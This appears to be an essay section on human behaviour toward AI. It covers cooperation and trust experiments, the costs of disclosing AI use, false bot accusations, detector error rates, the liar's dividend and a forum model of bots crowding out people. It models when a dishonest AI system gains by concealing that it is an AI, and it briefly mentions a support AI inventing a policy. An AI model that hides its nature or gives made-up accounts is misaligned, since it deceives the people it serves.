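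People may cooperate less with an AI because they expect little from it or because they feel little guilt about exploiting it. If the AI behaves well, someone with low expectations may change their mind, but someone who feels no guilt may exploit it even more. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) cites experiments by Karpus and colleagues that point to a lack of guilt. Participants expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person, but they cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about taking advantage of it. Dvorak and colleagues found evidence of both low expectations and low concern for the AI.

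### Where the gap closes

In Anwar and Georgalos's own experiment, where participants could chat with the AI, 234 people played seven prisoner's dilemma games, each expected to last five rounds. They played with either GPT-5.2 or another participant, and they knew which. Without any chat, they cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. This rose to 84% with a single chat before each game and 85% with a chat before every round. Participants who chatted with another person before every round cooperated about eight percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI. That difference was borderline significant, and in the last three games it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

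This does not show that talking removes the effect of the label, because the AI and human partners behaved differently. GPT-5.2 cooperated at the start of at least about nine games out of ten and rarely defected first, while human partners did not cooperate as consistently. The experiment also had no human pairs without chat, so we don't know whether people who couldn't talk would have cooperated less with the AI than with each other. It does show that people can cooperate at very high rates with a partner they know is an AI when they have a few minutes to agree on a plan and the AI keeps to it.

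In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) kept the partner's behaviour fixed and found no clear effect of the label. Their 236 participants played in groups of three people and one bot, which the experimenters described as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The pot grew by half, and the four players shared it equally. Average contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between the two labels, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than five tokens.

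Participants in these groups saw only the total contribution, so they could not tell what the bot had done or respond to it. The label also applied to only one of the three other players who benefited from their generosity, so a participant who cared nothing for an AI would still have had two people to consider. Mutzner and colleagues mention work by Makovi and colleagues that did find lower cooperation in groups where participants believed all their partners were machines. In that work, letting group members punish one another raised cooperation with machines, but the gap closed only when they could both reward and punish.

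Mutzner and colleagues also had participants play one round of the prisoner's dilemma afterwards and again found no effect. But they described the partner as another member of the group, who could have been human, so the result is little evidence of how participants would treat a known AI.

These differences in design can account for most of the disagreement. The gap appears when people deal with a single partner they know is an AI and cannot talk to. It is small or absent when they cannot tell which actions are the AI's, when most of those affected are human, or when the AI has made an agreement with them and kept it. No experiment has varied all these features together, so it is unclear which matters most.

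### Learning what AI partners are like

If an AI is a good partner, people who know it is an AI can learn this from experience. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, studied this with 975 participants. In each round of the game, a selector could keep ten points or entrust them to one of two candidates. Entrusted points tripled, and the chosen candidate decided how many of the 30 to return. The selector could ask both candidates one question before choosing. Half the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o, and the pairings changed every round, so selectors could learn about bots and people in general but not about individuals.

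The bots were much better partners, returning an average of 19.1 points in the first experiment, compared with 11.4 for the human candidates. But when the bots were unlabeled, selectors chose people 45% of the time and bots 41%. The bots' replies were more than twice as long as people's, and a selector who always picked the longer reply would have chosen a bot in 95% of the rounds that included one. Selectors missed this pattern and attributed some of the bots' generosity to people and some of the people's selfishness to bots.

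In a second experiment, icons in some groups showed which candidates were bots. In the first two rounds, selectors chose bots 36% of the time and people 53%, although they did not expect the bots to return less. By the second half of the game, they chose bots 54% of the time and people 39%. In longer games without icons, selectors also came to favour the bots, but they increasingly kept their points rather than trust anyone.

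In the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, by contrast, participants remained less cooperative with known bots for 50 rounds. Telling a further 190 participants beforehand that people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human made essentially no difference. The results may differ partly because selectors in the later experiment could compare bots with people side by side and see that the bots were more generous, whereas participants who played S++ had only one partner each.

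### When an AI may have written the message

People also judge one another by text that an AI may have helped to write. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, asked participants to imagine choosing a host on a lodging site like Airbnb and to rate hosts' trustworthiness from 0 to 100 from their profiles. The study varied only what participants believed about the profiles, all of which people had written.

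In the first experiment, one group believed that the hosts had written every profile, and the other believed that an AI system had generated them all from information the hosts supplied. Both groups gave an average rating of 66.64. In the second experiment, participants were told that hosts had written some profiles and an AI had written others, but not which ones. The more strongly they suspected that an AI had written a profile, the less they trusted its host.

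The third experiment tested whether uncertainty was the cause. Jakesch and colleagues chose 15 profiles that earlier readers had thought were human-written and 15 they had thought were AI-generated, and showed each participant five from each group.

| What participants believed | Human-like profiles | AI-like profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote them all | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| A mixture, with no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 |
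| A mixture, with each profile labelled | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| A mixture, and they had to guess who wrote each profile before rating it | 69.4 | 66.2 |

Participants distrusted AI-written host profiles only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written ones. The distrust persisted when labels showed which profiles were AI-written, so uncertainty about authorship can't have been the main cause. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people use authorship to judge hosts differently only when it differs between them. Some participants also thought that hosts who let an AI write their profile were lazy, which they couldn't infer if the site used AI to write everybody's profile.

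The penalty would not necessarily disappear if everyone suspected everyone. In the condition without a penalty, participants were sure that an AI had written every profile. People who think any counterpart might be an AI, but know that many are not, are in the mixed condition, where distrust did appear. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) makes this point about Amazon, where buyers can suspect any book because they cannot check how it was written.

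Readers can penalize AI use even without seeing human and AI writing side by side. Each participant in Zhu and Molnar's experiment read one email from one person, and those who believed a chatbot had written it rated the sender far lower. Readers in 2024 knew that other people wrote their own emails, so using a chatbot was a choice that could count against the sender. Presuming that every counterpart is an AI might therefore remove the penalty where everyone uses AI and nobody expects otherwise, but probably not where people still hope to find a person.

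### Lying to machines

The belief that a counterpart is a machine also affects how honest people are. Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, asked students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, with two Swiss francs for each success. Nobody could check any individual's report, but about half of all tosses should succeed. If a share c of the failures become successes in the reports, the reported success rate r will be 0.5 + 0.5c, so

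c = 2r − 1

| How students reported | Successes reported | Implied cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call with the experimenter | 53.8% | 7.6% |
| Text chat with the experimenter | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Automated call with the experimenter's recorded voice | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Online form | 61.7% | 23.4% |

Students cheated about three times as much with the form as on a call with a person. Hearing a recorded human voice made little difference. The researchers attribute this to people wanting to seem honest to whoever is listening. Consistent with this, students reporting to a machine were almost three times as likely as those reporting to a person to claim eight or more successes, but about equally likely to claim a less suspicious six or seven.

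In a second experiment, new students first did the task under identical conditions and then chose how to report another ten tosses. About half chose the form, and students were about four percentage points more likely to choose it for each extra success they had claimed in the first task. Dishonest people therefore seem to seek out machines when they have a chance to cheat.

These machines, a form and recorded prompts used in 2013 and 2014, were far simpler than today's AI systems. A machine that seems to pay attention may keep people more honest. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites two experiments in which people cheated less with a robot or digital avatar present than when alone, provided it signalled awareness of the situation, even if it could not intervene. Those experiments did not compare a machine with a person, so they are compatible with the Zurich result.

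In a more recent experiment by Anwar and Georgalos (2026), participants who promised GPT-5.2 that they would cooperate almost always did. But breaking a promise could have hurt them in later rounds, whereas a student who lied about a coin toss lost nothing. It remains unclear whether people would be as honest with a modern AI when they could lie to it without risk, for instance by telling a shop's AI assistant that a parcel never arrived.

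*Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes how people may also cheat more when an AI acts for them, but this is different from lying to an AI. In some cases, talking to a machine might even make people more candid. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that criticising a product could be easier when no person is there to take offence.

### What an AI loses by disclosing

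If people treat known AIs worse, an AI system that discloses what it is may get less trust, cooperation or business than if it had stayed silent. This difference is the disclosure penalty. Its size matters in practice because the EU's AI Act requires disclosure in many cases.

Early experiments suggested that the loss from disclosure could be large. In a field experiment that Luo and colleagues published in 2019, a financial company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. A voice chatbot sold as well as proficient human staff when it did not disclose that it was a chatbot, but purchases fell by about 80% when it disclosed this at the start of the call. However, these were cold calls, customers could hang up, and that generation of chatbots has long since been replaced. The ten-point loss that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found in the same year is more typical of the games.

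Much of the later evidence concerns people who admit to having used AI, rather than AI systems that admit to being AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments, reported in *The transparency dilemma* (2025), on supervisors, professors, analysts, investment funds and others. Those who disclosed using AI were always trusted less than those who did not, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust fell even when people softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it.

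Their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), examines why disclosure lowers trust. In an experiment and a replication, people who disclosed using AI seemed less typical in how they worked, less committed to the job and less authentic, and readers trusted them less as a result. The first reason may not last as AI use becomes typical, but using AI could still look like a lack of effort. Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the loss of trust will fade.

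Other recent results are more mixed. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews studies that found similar penalties in news but effects in both directions in advertising. All participants in these studies came from the United States, the Netherlands or Britain. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) showed news articles to 40 readers and found that a detailed account of how AI had contributed lowered trust and subscriptions, while a one-line notice only led readers to check sources more often. With so few readers, the experiment could have missed a small effect of the one-line notice on trust or subscriptions.

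Some evidence also suggests that disclosure can increase trust. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers of research abstracts speculated about who had written them if they saw no disclosure. A disclosure ended the speculation and made the text seem more trustworthy, although readers still rated abstracts written entirely by AI lowest. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), people who view AI favourably or believe it is accurate lose less trust when someone discloses using it.

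Staying silent is also risky, because the truth may come out. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, participants trusted people who used AI even less when somebody else exposed that use than when the users disclosed it themselves. The Cursor case fits this pattern, but customers were also angry about the invented policy, so it is unclear how much harm the concealment did.

### How the penalty depends on the presumption

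An AI that people already presume to be an AI would seem to have little to lose by saying so. A simple model makes this precise. Suppose that people give trust H to a known human and A to a known AI. If they weight the two by the presumption p, as in Zhu and Molnar's formula, a silent AI receives

S = (1 − p)H + pA

An AI that discloses receives A, so disclosing costs

S − A = (1 − p)(H − A)

Most label experiments measure the difference H − A. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, for example, compared bots that participants knew were bots with bots described to them as people. The ten points they found are therefore the loss from disclosing rather than impersonating a human. Under this model, the loss from disclosing rather than staying silent would be smaller.

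The risk of exposure fits into the same model. Let d be the chance that the truth comes out, and E the trust left afterwards. Silence then yields (1 − d)S + dE on average, and disclosing is better when

d > (S − A) / (S − E)

The table uses invented values of H = 0.8, A = 0.6 and E = 0.4.

| Presumption p | Trust if silent | Cost of disclosing | Disclosing pays if the chance of exposure exceeds |
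|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 9% |

As people become more suspicious, the penalty for disclosing falls from 0.18 to 0.02, and even a modest risk of exposure makes honesty the better policy. The exposure would usually have to come from outside the conversation, such as a leak, a journalist or a detector.

These figures are only illustrative. No published experiment seems to have set the presumption at several levels and measured the loss from disclosure at each. Existing evidence also casts doubt on several of the model's assumptions.

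The model assumes that people average the two levels of trust. Dvorak and colleagues came closest to testing this, because some of their participants did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was making the other player's decisions. The researchers combined all decisions into an index of how much they added to the players' payoffs. The index was 0.69 for a known human, 0.65 for a known AI and 0.71 for an unknown partner. Participants in the unknown condition handed 41% of their own decisions to ChatGPT and expected others to delegate too. With p at 0.41, averaging would give about 0.67. Participants instead treated unknown partners like people, so disclosing an AI would have lowered trust by the full H − A, however common AI was.

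Jakesch and colleagues' ratings also depart from a simple average. Hosts whose profiles seemed definitely human-written scored 78 for trust and those whose profiles seemed definitely AI-generated scored 62, but trust had already reached its lowest level once participants leaned even slightly towards AI. If people behave like this, the penalty for disclosure would stay high while most of them presume a human and then drop sharply once most lean towards AI.

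Disclosure may also have an effect apart from the information it gives. Under the model, people who already know they are dealing with an AI should not react when it says so. But in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, disclosing the use of AI reduced trust even when readers already knew AI had been used. If the same holds for AI systems that disclose their identity, some loss of trust would remain even at p = 1. Akpinar and colleagues' result suggests the opposite, that openness can restore some trust.

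H and A can change, and A can exceed H. Anwar and Georgalos cite Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis of 163 studies, in which people preferred an AI to a person when they thought it more capable and saw no need for personal treatment. In those cases disclosure would bring a gain. Disclosure eventually helped the bots in the selection game, which were more generous than people but got credit for it only once selectors could see which candidates were bots. An AI that doesn't disclose may keep some trust now, but it gives people no chance to learn that AIs can be trusted.

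Finally, the model treats silence as uninformative, which stops being true when many AI systems disclose. If a share t of them do so and people know this, the probability that a silent counterpart is an AI falls to

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

With p at 0.5 and four in five AI systems disclosing, the probability that a silent counterpart is an AI is about 0.17. The penalty for disclosing then rises from 0.10 to about 0.17, because silence now makes a counterpart look human. A dishonest AI system therefore gains more by saying nothing when more of the others are honest.

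## What happens to people wrongly taken for AI

When people take a stranger for an AI, they often cooperate less, trust less and lie more readily. A real person mistaken for an AI receives this worse treatment, and sometimes also anger at a deception that never happened. In a milder form of false suspicion, readers accept that a person exists but think an AI wrote the words. Much of the evidence concerns this form, which can still lose people work and damage their reputations.

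### Bot accusations on Twitter

People were accusing one another of being machines long before machines could hold a convincing conversation. *You are a Bot!* (Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, 2023) analysed 22.3 million English-language replies on Twitter (now X) that contained the word "bot", dated from April 2007 to December 2022 and were still online when collected. A language model trained on 2,000 replies labelled by two annotators classed 9.07 million of the collected replies as accusing another user of being a bot. Accusations made up an average of 17.4% of the collected replies each year before 2017 and 46.3% afterwards.

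The meaning of "bot" changed at about the same time. Assenmacher and colleagues trained models that place words close together when people use them in similar contexts. Up to 2016, the words closest to "bot" included "software", "script" and "machine". From 2017 they included "troll", "idiot" and "moron", and in some later years "Russian", "Chinese" and "shill". The accusations also became much more abusive, while a comparison set of ordinary replies did not.

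The targets changed too. In the early years, users accused accounts that repeatedly posted the same greeting, or companies that answered every complaint with the same sentence. In 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of accused tweets concerned political disputes, such as elections and vaccination. Assenmacher and colleagues conclude that "bot" had become a way to deny an opponent's humanity, and with it their right to an opinion.

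They also used Botometer, a popular program that estimates how likely an account is to be automated, to score 13,638 accounts that at least two users had directly accused of being bots. Accounts accused before 2017 had much higher scores than those accused later. Before 2017, accounts with more accusers tended to have somewhat higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.23). From 2017 on, the number of accusers was almost unrelated to the score (a correlation of 0.08).

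These scores don't show how many accusations were false. Botometer makes mistakes, and the researchers could not score accounts that had disappeared, which probably included many bots that Twitter had removed. But neither problem obviously explains why the scores dropped just when "bot" became an insult.

Someone who calls an opponent a Russian bot may know that the opponent is human. In that case, the accused gains nothing by proving it. Because accusers may not mean what they say, a count of accusations, like a poll about how often people meet AI, is a poor measure of how many bots there are.

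Accusations often followed political lines. Assenmacher and colleagues used the accounts people followed to estimate the political leanings of 2,670 pairs of accusers and accused in the United States. Most accusations came from left-leaning users and targeted right-leaning ones. Left-leaning users also accused each other fairly often, while right-leaning users rarely did.

This pattern does not prove that disagreement makes people take accounts for bots. In an experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues, described by Assenmacher and colleagues, participants in general were no more likely to take an account for a bot when they disagreed with its politics. More experienced Twitter users were more likely to do so, perhaps because they used "bot" to express disapproval.

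The Twitter data end a month after ChatGPT's release. Since then, some people have made a hobby of judging what is AI. Jaron Mink, a computer scientist interviewed in *The rise of AI suspicion* (De Vos, 2026), describes a study of two subreddits where people do this, which covered over 13,000 posts and 222,000 comments.

### Who looks like an AI

*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) tested whether readers suspect some groups more than others of using AI. In three experiments with 940 American adults in total, each participant read four press releases by supposed freelance writers, whose names and photographs suggested a gender, race or nationality. People had written all the press releases, but the researchers made a few sentences wordier in half of them, changing "friendly villagers" to "affable villagers", for example. Participants knew that the freelancers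 might have used AI.

| Supposed writers | Share suspected of using AI | Was the difference significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 42.2% and 35.3% | Yes, but it appeared only in the wordier texts |
| White men and Black men | 40.2% and 37.2% | No |
| East Asian men and white American men | 42.0% and 35.1% | Yes, but not once the analysis included writing style |

Style mattered more consistently than nationality or race. In the second and third experiments, the wordier texts raised suspicion whoever had supposedly written them.

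Participants also rated how likely they were to hire each freelancer, from 0 to 100. Those who did not suspect AI gave ratings of about 70 to 80, while those who strongly suspected it gave about 40. The drop was similar for every group of freelancers, so if some groups suffer more from suspicion, that is probably because readers suspect them more often.

Kadoma and colleagues did not assign suspicion at random, so part of the drop may have another cause. For example, someone who thinks a press release is bad may both suspect that AI wrote it and decide against hiring the writer. But Zhu and Molnar randomly assigned readers' beliefs about authorship, and believing that a chatbot wrote the text still lowered ratings of the sender, so suspicion itself probably causes some of the harm.

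Accusations in schools may be less evenly spread than these experiments suggest. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white or Latino teenagers. The survey relied on self-reports, but it concerned real accusations, whereas Kadoma and colleagues asked strangers about invented freelancers.

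A formal or regular style can also attract suspicion. Chambers and Kelley describe a professor who was accused by a correspondent of writing emails with AI, and who thought being autistic was the reason. An autistic student whose professor had accused her of using AI described her own writing as "formulaic".

### Suspicion inside a conversation

People may hear the same words differently once they suspect that a machine is speaking. In 2018 Google presented Duplex, an AI system that telephones businesses to make bookings and sounds like a person. The news site VentureBeat later published a recording of a restaurant booking made through the service. The caller was a person, but viewers searched the recording for signs of a machine. One pointed to a pause of a second and a half near the start, and another thought the caller had come to the point too directly. The caller had also begun one answer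 with "it's" and then started again.

People often pause and correct themselves, so these cues have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely have changed anyone's mind. But a suspicious listener can hear a smooth answer as scripted and a stumble as a software fault or an imitation of human hesitation, so the caller could have done very little to convince such a listener that they were human.

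In 1967, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel described a related effect in an experiment without computers. Ten students asked someone they believed was a trainee counsellor yes-or-no questions about a personal problem. The answers came from a table of random numbers, but the students usually heard them as sensible advice. When the answers seemed contradictory, some students became suspicious, stopped treating the replies as answers and, for a time, did not want to continue.

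This suggests that people normally work hard to make sense of what others say, but that suspicion can make them stop, so that even a real person seems less coherent. People make the opposite mistake just as easily. Lenny is a set of recorded phrases in an old man's voice that people use to waste telemarketers' time. In 2017 Sahin, Relieu and Francillon analysed 200 calls to Lenny, which lasted ten minutes on average. Callers openly recognised that they were talking to a machine in only 5% of the calls. Some decided that the man must be senile because he kept repeating himself.

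Call-centre workers are regularly suspected of being AI. Slashdot's *Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI* quotes a Bloomberg report on agents in Australia, Canada, Greece and the United States. Seth, who works for the outsourcing firm Concentrix, said callers asked him about once a week whether he was an AI. Sarah, who works in benefits fraud prevention for the US government, said it happened to her three or four times a month. One caller questioned Seth about his hobbies for around 20 minutes, even asking what kind of fishing rod he used. Jessica Lindsey, the American Express agent mentioned earlier, said callers shouted at her and hung up, sometimes leaving her in tears. According to Landymore, offering to say whatever would prove she was human often made things worse.

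Employers are partly responsible for the confusion. Landymore reports that Seth had to follow a script exactly or risk losing his job. Nell Geiser of the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, said that monitoring software could now flag an agent for using the wrong words or tone of voice. Such rules make human agents sound more like machines. In signal detection terms, the two distributions overlap more, so callers have more trouble telling a person from an AI.

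These interviews don't show how common such calls are, and the problem is not entirely new. A Slashdot commenter who had worked in a call centre in about 2004 recalled being asked about once a month whether they were a real person. Callers who hang up on a real agent also lose out, because they probably have to go through the automated system again to reach another person.

### Detectors as a source of accusations

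Software that classifies text as human or AI can also lead to false accusations. How often this happens depends heavily on the detector, the kind of text and how people interpret the result.

Concern that detectors mistake non-native writers for AI dates mainly from a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues. As *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recounts, they gave seven detectors essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English test. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the essays as AI-generated, while the detectors rarely flagged native speakers' writing. Turnitin, which sells a detector, responded that it found a significant gap between the two groups only in texts under 300 words, according to Chambers and Kelley.

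Students taking a language test differ from other writers in more than their English. For example, they write about different topics. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing 135,389 documents by non-native speakers with the same documents after a professional editor had revised them. It tests both versions with 13 openly available detectors. The table shows how often six of these detectors flagged documents from 2018 to 2022, which people almost certainly wrote without a modern language model.

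| Detector | Original flagged as AI | Edited version flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Two of these detectors would have either cleared every author or flagged every author. Editing made some detectors more likely to flag text as AI-written and others less likely, so a writer could not rely on more polished English for protection. These results show that some detectors respond to style even when the author and content stay the same. Park and colleagues had no documents by native speakers, so they could not test whether non-native writers fare worse.

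Chambers and Kelley found a smaller effect when they ran nearly 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut the posts to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. OpenAI built this detector to recognise GPT-2, so the result may not apply to current products.

The best commercial detectors now make far fewer mistakes with long texts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three of them, as available in June 2026, on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 well-known authors and predated ChatGPT. Three AI models wrote the others, either from a short prompt or in imitation of one of these authors.

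| Detector | Human passages flagged as AI | AI passages missed, short prompt | AI passages missed, imitated style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false accusations concerned fiction. Pangram and GPTZero made none, but if the passages were independent, a detector with a true false-accusation rate of about 0.6% (3 / 495) would still have a 5% chance of the same result. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, puts its rate at roughly one in 10,000, according to 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*. At that rate, a million human-written posts would lead to about 100 false accusations, compared with about 6,000 at 0.6%.

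Other tests also suggest that the rate is low. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* reports a teacher's test in which Pangram rated all 278 student responses from before ChatGPT as human. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives for Pangram and GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT. But these detectors can label a text "mixed", and GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted that label as AI use and accepted less confident verdicts. A teacher or employer who treats any sign of AI as proof will therefore wrongly accuse many more people than the headline figures suggest.

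Short texts and conversations are harder for detectors to classify. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found that a single threshold produced very different false-positive rates for different kinds of writing, and recommends against making decisions about individuals from a short-text detector alone. In the test by Hager and colleagues described earlier, GPTZero classified only 77% of single transcripts correctly, so its clean record on essays and stories is weak evidence of how well it works on chat messages.

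### The dispute on Substack

In July 2026 the newsletter platform Substack began letting readers scan any new post with Pangram, an AI detector, to see what percentage of it was AI-generated (McPhee, 2026, *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature*). Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, argued that hidden AI use undermines trust in authors and threatens their livelihoods.

Many writers objected. Some had used AI and resented the label, so they weren't falsely suspected, but others hadn't used AI and feared being labeled by mistake. The ghostwriter Alice Lemee said that one false accusation could damage a writer's reputation almost irreversibly. Sam Illingworth, a professor who writes about AI, told 404 Media that using detectors starts from suspicion and leaves no room for dialogue.

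Substack let writers switch off scanning, report results they thought were wrong and have them removed, and add a statement about how they work. A spokesperson said the scans did not affect how easily readers could discover a post. But a writer who switches off scanning may look as if they have something to hide.

In *I'm Deleting Substack Because of AI*, Lizabeth (2026), whose first language is not English, describes writing a post in a notes app and finding that Substack's detector classed it as AI-generated. Even after Lizabeth shortened some sentences, the score was 67%. Months later, the same text came back as 100% human. This is one person's unverified account, and an update to Pangram might explain the change. Still, a corrected score months later does little to help a writer whose readers have already seen the first one.

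Net Influencer's *Substack Launches AI-Detection Tools With Pangram to Flag AI Generated Content* reports that Substack's Pangram scan works on anything longer than 100 words. Epoch AI's passages were about 500 words long, so its results may not hold for the shortest posts. Techtrenches.dev points out that a reader requests the scan but the result reflects on the writer. Readers therefore lose nothing by scanning a post on a whim, even if the result is wrong.

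A low average error rate can also hide how unevenly the errors are spread. If mistakes were random and happened once in 10,000 posts, a writer with 200 posts would have about a 2% chance of ever being wrongly flagged as AI. But if a detector reacts to style, and each writer's style stays the same, most writers will never be wrongly flagged while a few will be flagged repeatedly.

### The liar's dividend

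Suspicion can also help people with something to hide. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim that an AI made it. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander on trial who says that a real recording of an unlawful order is a voice clone. The claim can be useful even if the judges reject it, since the other side may have to spend time and money proving the recording is real.

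*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as an inference from how common people believe fakes to be. In a simple version, suppose that people believe a share f of such recordings are fake. Suppose also that a share s of genuine recordings carry a digital signature that fakes cannot have. The probability that people give to an unsigned recording being fake is then

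D = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − s))

In an invented example, people believe that one recording in ten is fake, and nobody signs recordings. Someone caught on a genuine recording can then expect others to see a 10% chance that it is fake. If 80% of genuine recordings and no fakes are signed, that chance rises to 36% for an unsigned recording, but a signed one can no longer be denied. Because these doubts depend on what people believe, frequent warnings about fakes could make genuine recordings easier to deny even if fakes did not become more common.

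People may decide what to believe on grounds other than whether AI was involved. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined replies to a March 2024 tweet containing a supposed recording of General al-Burhan of Sudan. The person who posted it accused the general of ordering soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators found that the recording was AI-generated, but only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. People mostly rejected the tweet because it conflicted with their political views, and some believed the recording but not the story that came with it.

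That recording was fake, so the people who rejected it were right, and the case does not test the liar's dividend. But if people judge genuine recordings the same way, blaming AI would mainly give a politician's supporters another reason to believe what they already believed. The dividend should be larger among people who have not taken sides, such as judges or employers.

The same excuse could work for written conversations. Someone confronted with their own abusive messages could say that an AI agent had sent them. The excuse would not sound absurd, because in the group chat DiResta described, an agent had been replying from its owner's account.

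### Is false suspicion an acceptable price?

Someone could accept that all these harms are real and still think more suspicion is worthwhile, because a call-centre agent usually recovers from a rude call, while a person who sends their savings to a fake suitor may not. In the earlier example with one AI among every ten counterparts, greater suspicion is worthwhile only if being fooled is more than about nine times as harmful as a false accusation. It probably is when a stranger asks for a large sum of money. But someone who is fooled when choosing a freelancer or reading a newsletter may lose little, while a falsely accused writer may lose a job.

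The harm to people wrongly taken for AI also depends on how suspicious people respond. A bank customer who hangs up and calls the number printed on their card takes a few minutes of an honest employee's time and accuses nobody. Calling back also protects the customer against human swindlers. Shouting at the employee and demanding proof that they are human does more harm and gives no such protection.

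The people who benefit from suspicion are not necessarily the ones it harms. Suspicion helps a reader avoid some AI-written newsletters, but mistaken suspicion harms writers whose style happens to resemble an AI's and workers whose employers make them follow a script. Suspicion also helps some deceivers, who can dismiss real evidence against them as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

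## How suspicion can drive honest participants away

People who are often mistaken for AI get fewer replies and colder treatment, and some may decide that taking part isn't worth the effort. As they leave and the AI systems stay, the AI share of participants rises, and suspicion that was exaggerated at first becomes more accurate. This is the lemons mechanism, which economists first described in markets where buyers cannot judge quality. The logic is sound, but much of the recent trouble on online platforms has other causes, often the volume of machine-made material.

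### Akerlof's used cars

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how hidden quality can ruin a market. Americans call a car that turns out to be defective a lemon. Owners know whether their car is a lemon, but buyers find out only after paying.

Suppose that half the cars are good and half are lemons, with these invented values:

| | Worth to its owner | Worth to a buyer |
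|---|---|---|
| Good car | £8,000 | £10,000 |
| Lemon | £2,000 | £4,000 |

A buyer who can't tell good cars from lemons will offer at most the average, £7,000. Owners of good cars refuse, because their cars are worth £8,000 to them, so only lemons remain for sale. Once buyers realise this, they offer no more than £4,000. No good cars are sold, even though each could have been sold at a price that suited both sides. An honest owner cannot fix this by promising that the car is good, since the owner of a lemon can make the same promise.

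Whether good cars are sold depends on the share of cars that are good, g. Buyers will pay up to £4,000 + £6,000 × g, which reaches £8,000 when g is two-thirds. Above that share, owners of good cars are willing to sell.

On a forum where AI systems pass for people, a reader who wants to talk to a person but cannot tell which posters are people will put less effort into replying to all of them. Human posters may then leave, just as owners of good used cars leave a market where buyers cannot tell good cars from lemons and so offer less for every car. The bots cost little to run and can keep posting without replies, so their operators have little reason to withdraw them.

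### A forum with hidden bots

A small model shows how far this could go. It is an illustration, and its numbers don't describe any real forum.

Suppose that 100 people might each write one post, and that B bots each write one. Each post has one reader, who decides whether to reply. A reply is worth V to the reader if the poster is a person and nothing if it is a bot. If readers presume with probability p that a poster is a bot, they expect a reply to be worth (1 − p)V on average. Replying also takes effort, which readers count as a loss of between zero and V, spread evenly across them. They reply when this loss is smaller than the value they expect, so a share 1 − p of them reply.

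A person who posts therefore has a 1 − p chance of a reply. If posters' costs also range evenly, from zero to the value of a reply, a share 1 − p of the 100 people will post. The actual share of bots among posters is then

B / (B + 100(1 − p))

If the presumption is accurate, p equals this share. Solving the equation gives p = B / 100 when there are fewer than 100 bots.

| Bots | Bot share if no people had left | People who still post | Actual bot share |
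|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 80 | 20% |
| 60 | 37.5% | 40 | 60% |
| 90 | 47% | 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 50% | 0 | 100% |

Each extra bot drives away one person. With 60 bots, 40 people still post and 40% of them get a reply, so people have 16 exchanges with each other, compared with 100 on a forum without bots.

The people who put the most effort into posting leave first. If careful posts take more effort than careless ones, the average human post may also get worse, which gives readers another reason not to reply.

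### Suspicion that partly confirms itself

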